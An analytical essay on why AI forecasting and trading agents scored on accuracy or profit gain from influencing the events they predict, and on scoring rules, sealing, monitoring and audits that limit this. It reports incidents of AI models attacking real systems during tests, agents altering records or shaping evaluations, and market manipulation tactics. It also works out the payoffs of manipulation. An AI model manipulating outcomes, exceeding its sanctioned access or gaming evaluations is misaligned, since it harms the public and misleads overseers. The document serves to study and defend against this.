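For an event with a true chance of q, the best expected Brier score is q(1 − q), or 0.25 for a coin toss. If the agent can raise the chance from 0.5 to 0.8 and then reports 0.80, its expected score improves to 0.16. Lowering the chance to 0.2 and reporting 0.20 would give the same score, because the best expected score depends only on how predictable the event is.

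An agent gains more from making an outcome slightly more likely when that outcome is already likely. Raising its probability from 50% to 55% improves the best expected score by only 0.0025, while raising it from 85% to 90% improves the score by 0.0375.

The agent can also try to influence the event after it has submitted its forecast. If the event has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p² − 2pq + q, where lower is better. If the agent reported 0.80, every 10 percentage points it adds to the event's probability improve its expected score by 0.06. If it reported 0.50, it gains nothing by changing that probability. Locking forecasts at a deadline therefore doesn't remove the incentive to influence the event for an agent that reported anything other than 0.50.

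Scoring an agent on its edge over the market, meaning the market's Brier score minus the agent's, rewards it more for causing outcomes the market considers unlikely. Suppose the organisers record the market price m before the agent acts, and the agent then changes the event's probability to q and reports q. Its expected edge is (m − q)². If the price is $0.90 and the agent can settle the outcome, it gets an edge of 0.01 by making the event certain and 0.81 by preventing it. Its own Brier score would be a perfect zero in both cases.

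A trading agent's reward for influencing an event grows with the size of its bet. An agent that holds 10,000 Yes contracts and raises the event's chance from 50% to 80% gains $3,000 on average.

### Forecasts that change events

A forecast can change the event it predicts simply because people read it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls such predictions performative. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

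Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes an event's true chance 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0.60 is then self-consistent, because it produces a chance of exactly 0.6, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. To find the best report, put q = 0.3 + 0.5p into the formula for the expected score:

p² − 2p(0.3 + 0.5p) + 0.3 + 0.5p = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The expected score falls steadily as p rises, so the agent does best by reporting 1.00. That raises the true chance to 0.8 and gives an expected score of 0.20. The forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, yet it scores better than the accurate one.

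In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, a forecast of 0.60 is "performatively stable" because it is the best forecast for the situation it creates. A forecast of 1.00 is "performatively optimal" because it gets the best score once its own effects are counted.

The example is a case of the model in Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), where an event's chance moves part of the way towards the forecast. In the example, the chance starts at 60% and moves halfway. Chan proves that no strictly proper score makes honest reporting the best choice in this model, unless the event's original chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If the chance moves only a fifth of the way, an agent scored by the Brier rule gets its best expected score by reporting about 63% for an event that starts at 60%, and 90% for one that starts at 80%.

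A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. A forecast that a candidate is nearly certain to win might lead her supporters to stay at home. In Chan's model of this effect, extreme forecasts pull the event's probability towards 50%, so the agent scores better by reporting a less extreme probability than the one the event had before the forecast.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that change the chance of the event, in a way that the forecaster knows and the organisers don't. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the chance that results from it. For every strictly proper score, there is a case with only one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. If the link between forecast and chance is a random smooth curve, the best-scoring forecast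 is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it is 0 or 1.

They also calculate how wrong the forecasts can be. If each percentage point added to a yes/no forecast moves the true chance by at most L points, the report p with the best expected Brier score is at most L × |p − 0.5| from the true chance. With L = 0.2, the error is at most 10 points. It can reach 10 points if, for example, the self-consistent forecast is 87.5%. The agent then scores best by reporting 100%, which makes the true chance 90%.

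To estimate the typical error, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. But forecasts in these simulations strongly influenced the outcomes. For a benchmark forecast that hardly anyone reads, both L and the error would be close to zero.

Even an honest agent may be able to choose which outcome becomes likely. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match the forecast once it was published. The expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives an honest agent no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run unlikely. A dishonest agent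 would do best by reporting that a run is certain, which under the example's formula would make a run 94.6% likely and give an expected score of 0.054.

### Can a different score remove the incentive?

For yes/no questions, organisers can make a forecast's error as small as they like if they know the maximum effect a forecast could have on the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with an unusual proper score that penalises mistakes exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Any other score that achieves the same accuracy would have similarly uneven penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

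A different aim is to make influence harmless. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies scores that never reward an agent for acting against the organiser's interests. One of its examples is a company whose internal market on a product launch encourages sabotage.

One such score gives the agent a bonus of 1 point if the product launches and subtracts its Brier score whether or not it does. An agent that forecasts a launch with probability p then gets 1 − (1 − p)² points if the product launches and −p² points if it doesn't. The first figure is at least as large as the second for every p, so sabotaging the launch never raises the agent's score. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so it gives the agent no reason to lie about the launch.

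Shi and colleagues prove that, with n agents, this protection can in the worst case require the organiser to pay on the order of n times as much as under an ordinary mechanism, presumably because each potential saboteur needs a separate reward.

Points on an AI leaderboard cost nothing, so the expense of the bonus would not matter. But every agent would receive the same bonus if the product launched, so the bonus would not change their ranking, and an agent trying only to finish first would still gain from sabotaging the launch. Organisers would also have to decide which outcome they wanted for each question, which would be awkward for an election.

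Sometimes a forecaster controls the outcome almost completely. A worker who predicts that a task will take five hours but finishes in three can look perfectly accurate by waiting two hours to hand it in. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) design scores that deduct more for each hour of delay than the worker could gain from a more accurate prediction. They assume that workers cannot claim to have finished before the work is done. An organiser could use the same kind of score when asking a coding agent how long its own job will take.

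An agent can also influence outcomes when its forecasts guide decisions. Suppose a company asks an agent about two products, one with a 60% chance of success and one with a 5% chance, and launches whichever looks better. The agent expects a Brier score of 0.24 if the company launches the first and 0.0475 if it launches the second (lower is better). By forecasting a 0% chance for the first product, the agent can steer the company to the second. The false forecast is then never scored, because the first product is never launched.

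Hudson proves in *Joint Scoring Rules* that competition can remove this incentive if one agent's gain is always another's loss. If two equally well-informed agents are each scored on the difference between their own Brier score and the other's, both expect a result of zero whichever product the company launches, so neither gains from the more predictable choice.

Competition does not remove the reward for secret influence. Suppose nine agents report 0.50 for an event, while a tenth secretly raises its chance to 0.80 and reports 0.80. The tenth expects to beat the others by 0.09. Its advantage would disappear if the others knew about the influence and raised their forecasts to 0.80.

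### When traders control the event

Companies have used prediction markets among their employees to forecast their own projects. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market on whether a project will finish on time. The traders start with different beliefs, dislike risk, take the market price as given, and can each spend effort to change the project's odds. Those who bet on success help the project and those who bet on failure obstruct it, so some of their effort cancels out.

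When two equally cautious traders bet on opposite sides of a project's success, their efforts to influence it do not fully cancel, and the net effect is to push its chance of success towards 50%. Suppose the optimist puts that chance at 40% and the pessimist at 10%. An effort that raises the odds by half takes the optimist's estimate to 50%, while an equal effort against the project lowers the pessimist's estimate only to about 7%. The optimist has more to gain and so tries harder. A lone agent scored with the Brier rule has the opposite incentive, because its expected score improves as events become more certain.

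Traders who control an outcome may also collude without talking to each other. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each vote 0 or 1, and a contract pays the average of their votes in dollars. Before voting, each may trade once with an automatic dealer like Hanson's. The price starts at $0.50, and Alice trades first. If she raises the price, Bob knows she will vote 1, because her profit depends on a high result.

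Suppose the market is based on the Brier score and Alice raises the price to p. Bob can earn (1 − p)² by voting with her and moving the price to $1, or (p − 0.5)² by voting against her and moving it to $0.50. He earns more by joining her whenever p is below 0.75. Alice therefore stops at 0.75, both vote 1, and she takes three-quarters of the dealer's money while he takes the rest. Bob's private information about the right answer never affects his vote.

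The price becomes informative again if Bob is very unlikely to trade and votes honestly when he doesn't. Alice then has to predict his vote, and her trade reveals what she expects. In one example from Chakraborty and Das, collusion is Alice's best plan whenever Bob's chance of trading exceeds about 5%.

In the game, two traders alone decide the outcome, so it has little bearing on national elections. It is more relevant to a small poll or a product rating, especially if AI agents supply many of the votes. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than two strangers, although Chakraborty and Das did not test AI agents.

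Traders can affect the outcomes of some real contracts from a computer. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over a five-minute period. After these launched in February 2026, the net flow of orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. Prices then partly reversed, as expected if traders had been pushing the price rather than reacting to news.

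In the periods with the most suspicious trading, the side with a 90–100% chance lost 34% of the time when the late orders went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators because those accounts profited in the suspicious periods, but profit is not direct evidence of intent. An AI agent with money on both exchanges could copy the tactic. An honest agent could not have protected itself from it by forecasting the Bitcoin price more accurately beforehand.

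### What could today's agents do?

To manipulate an outcome, an agent must be able to carry out a plan that changes the event. It also needs an opportunity and a reason to act.

An agent's opportunity to influence outcomes varies greatly between tests. An agent that only reads supplied news articles and returns a number has almost no opportunity, as long as its forecast stays secret until the event is over. An agent with an email account could write to the person who runs a data source, and one with money could pay somebody to act. A forecaster with a large audience could influence events just by publishing its forecasts.

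Sealing forecasts in Foresight Arena does not stop them from influencing outcomes, because they are unsealed at the forecasting deadline, when the event may still be undecided. This matters little while few people read the forecasts, but a well-known forecasting agent might affect share prices or how people vote.

Prediction Arena's agents can do more, because they trade real money. They can also search and take notes, but they cannot run their own programs or open files, and the system rejects any attempt to use another tool. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents can't affect anything outside the approved tools.

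This is convincing for the agents themselves in most markets, since a model with those tools cannot, for example, change a temperature reading. But the Kalshi contracts include AI model rankings and events in the AI industry, which the models' developers can affect by deciding when to release a new model. With $10,000 in each account, it would make no sense for a company to reschedule a release to win a bet, but it might care much more about finishing first in a famous evaluation. Restricting the agent's tools would not prevent its developer from influencing these outcomes.

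Restrictions on tools can also fail. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

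The false instructions do not fully explain the attacks. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. But the models always kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

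These incidents are good evidence that evaluated agents can affect the outside world when a safeguard fails, but weak evidence that an agent would manipulate an event it had bet on. In the July cases, the models were told to attack a computer system and attacked the wrong one. A forecasting agent would have to think of influencing the event without being told to, and then choose to do it.

Other work by Anthropic bears more directly on motive. Its case studies describe agents that acted against their users' instructions, including some that altered records or tried to shape an evaluation. An agent trying to change a ruling might do the same. But researchers chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how often a forecasting agent would behave this way.

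None of these papers or incident reports documents an AI agent changing a real event, or its resolution, to win a bet or improve a forecasting score. A subtle attempt might escape notice, because an email asking a reporter for a correction looks much the same whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### Would training on forecast scores teach influence?

If nothing the agent does in training can affect the outcomes, the training cannot reward it for influencing them. This is true of training on old questions, and of training on new ones if the developer keeps the forecasts private.

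Published forecasts are less safe, but a common way of training on them still leads to honest forecasts. Suppose the event's chance is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. If the first model forecasts 0.50, the event happens 55% of the time. A second model trained on those results forecasts 0.55, which raises the chance to 57.5%. Later models approach 0.60, where the forecast equals the chance. They don't continue to 1.00 because each round of training fits the forecast to past outcomes as fixed data.

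Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining settles on a stable forecast if the penalty for errors is suitably smooth and curved, as the Brier score is, and forecasts do not affect events too strongly. Otherwise it may never settle. For example, if a 90% forecast of an outbreak leads to precautions that cut the chance to 10%, and a 10% forecast makes people careless enough to raise it to 90%, retraining would swing between the two forecasts forever. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training in small steps also leads to self-consistent forecasts under the right conditions, as does a prediction market in which each trader has only a small effect.

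Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before getting a good score, so it is riskier when the agent can act during training. If posting a rumour made an event more predictable, training could reinforce the posting as well as the forecast, even if neither the developer nor the model had planned it.

The agent would have to learn both to influence an event and to adjust its forecast to match. If it raises an event's chance from 50% to 80% but still reports 0.50, its Brier score stays at 0.25. If it also changes its forecast to 0.80, its expected score improves by 0.09. A statistical test would need about 44 such questions to detect that gain with 80% power. If the agent could raise the chance only to 52%, the gain would be 0.0004 and the test would need about 15,000 questions. Training is not a statistical test, but these figures suggest that an agent would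 learn strong, crude influence much more readily than subtle influence.

A trading agent could learn to influence outcomes more easily than a forecasting agent, because it does not also have to revise a forecast. Once it holds Yes contracts, anything that makes the event more likely increases its profit.

There is little experimental evidence on whether AI agents would learn to influence the outcomes they are scored on. Chan, and separately Oesterheld and colleagues, calculated which reports would score best in simple models, but neither paper trained a language model in a world that its forecasts could change. Researchers could run that kind of training safely in a simulation. They could let half the agents send messages to simulated voters, train all the agents on the same forecasting score, and check whether those with messaging learned to use it to make elections more predictable.

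Even without such training, an agent might think of influencing events. Prediction Arena's instructions describe each model as an autonomous trader focused on maximising profit. A capable model with that goal and an email account could work out that it can make money by changing an event. Organisers should therefore state in the instructions that agents may not try to affect the events. This rule is easy to add, but the July incidents showed that instructions about a test can't replace controls on it.

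### Limiting an agent's influence

Keeping forecasts sealed until the event is over removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. It doesn't stop an agent from using its other tools to influence the outcome, and it doesn't test how the agent would behave once people started reading its forecasts.

Organisers could test whether publishing forecasts changes outcomes by publishing a random half of them and sealing the rest. Suppose events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time when the forecast is sealed and 85% of the time when it is published. Organisers would need about 700 such questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

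Read-only tools are the strongest protection against an agent acting on the world. Even with these, an agent that opens a web page may add to the page's visitor count, and some forecasting questions are about such counts. Giving every agent the same saved articles prevents this, but then the test no longer measures how well agents search.

Somebody also has to check that the restrictions work. After the July incidents, Anthropic built an automatic monitor to detect models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal evaluations also found several faulty set-ups that models had used, although none had led to harm outside the test. A forecasting agent that needs the internet for news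 is harder to monitor this way, because the monitor has to distinguish reading about events from influencing them.

Excluding questions about the entrants would remove those on AI rankings. Organisers can also leave out contracts that depend on an asset's price at a single moment, although a small change to the question is sometimes enough. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling its five-minute Bitcoin contracts on the average price over the last 60 seconds, and Dai, Jia and Yu found that the suspicious trading largely disappeared afterwards. Longer contracts were also safer, with order flow on Binance rising by only about 7% in the final ten seconds of the fifteen-minute version.

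Small stakes reduce the reward for manipulation in a trading test, but organisers should limit the possible payout as well as the amount spent. Prediction Arena's limit of 15% per market lets an agent with $10,000 spend $1,500 on one market. If enough contracts were on offer at 5 cents, the agent could buy 30,000 and collect $30,000 by making the event happen. The publicity from finishing first is another reward for manipulation, and a spending limit doesn't reduce it.

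Logs help organisers find manipulation afterwards. Zhang and colleagues keep each agent's reasoning, searches, notes and tool use. Organisers could check these records whenever an agent profits from a very unlikely result. The records would not reveal a developer who acted outside the test, and checking them can't undo the harm.

Chan's model can be used to estimate how much the threat of an audit would change an agent's report. In the example where the best report was 1.00 and the honest one 0.60, the agent's best report falls to 0.70 if it expects an audit penalty equal to half the squared gap between its report and 0.60. Doubling the penalty lowers the best report to 0.65, but no finite penalty brings it down to 0.60. Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Organisers of a public contest could instead penalise the developer by disqualifying every agent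 it has entered.
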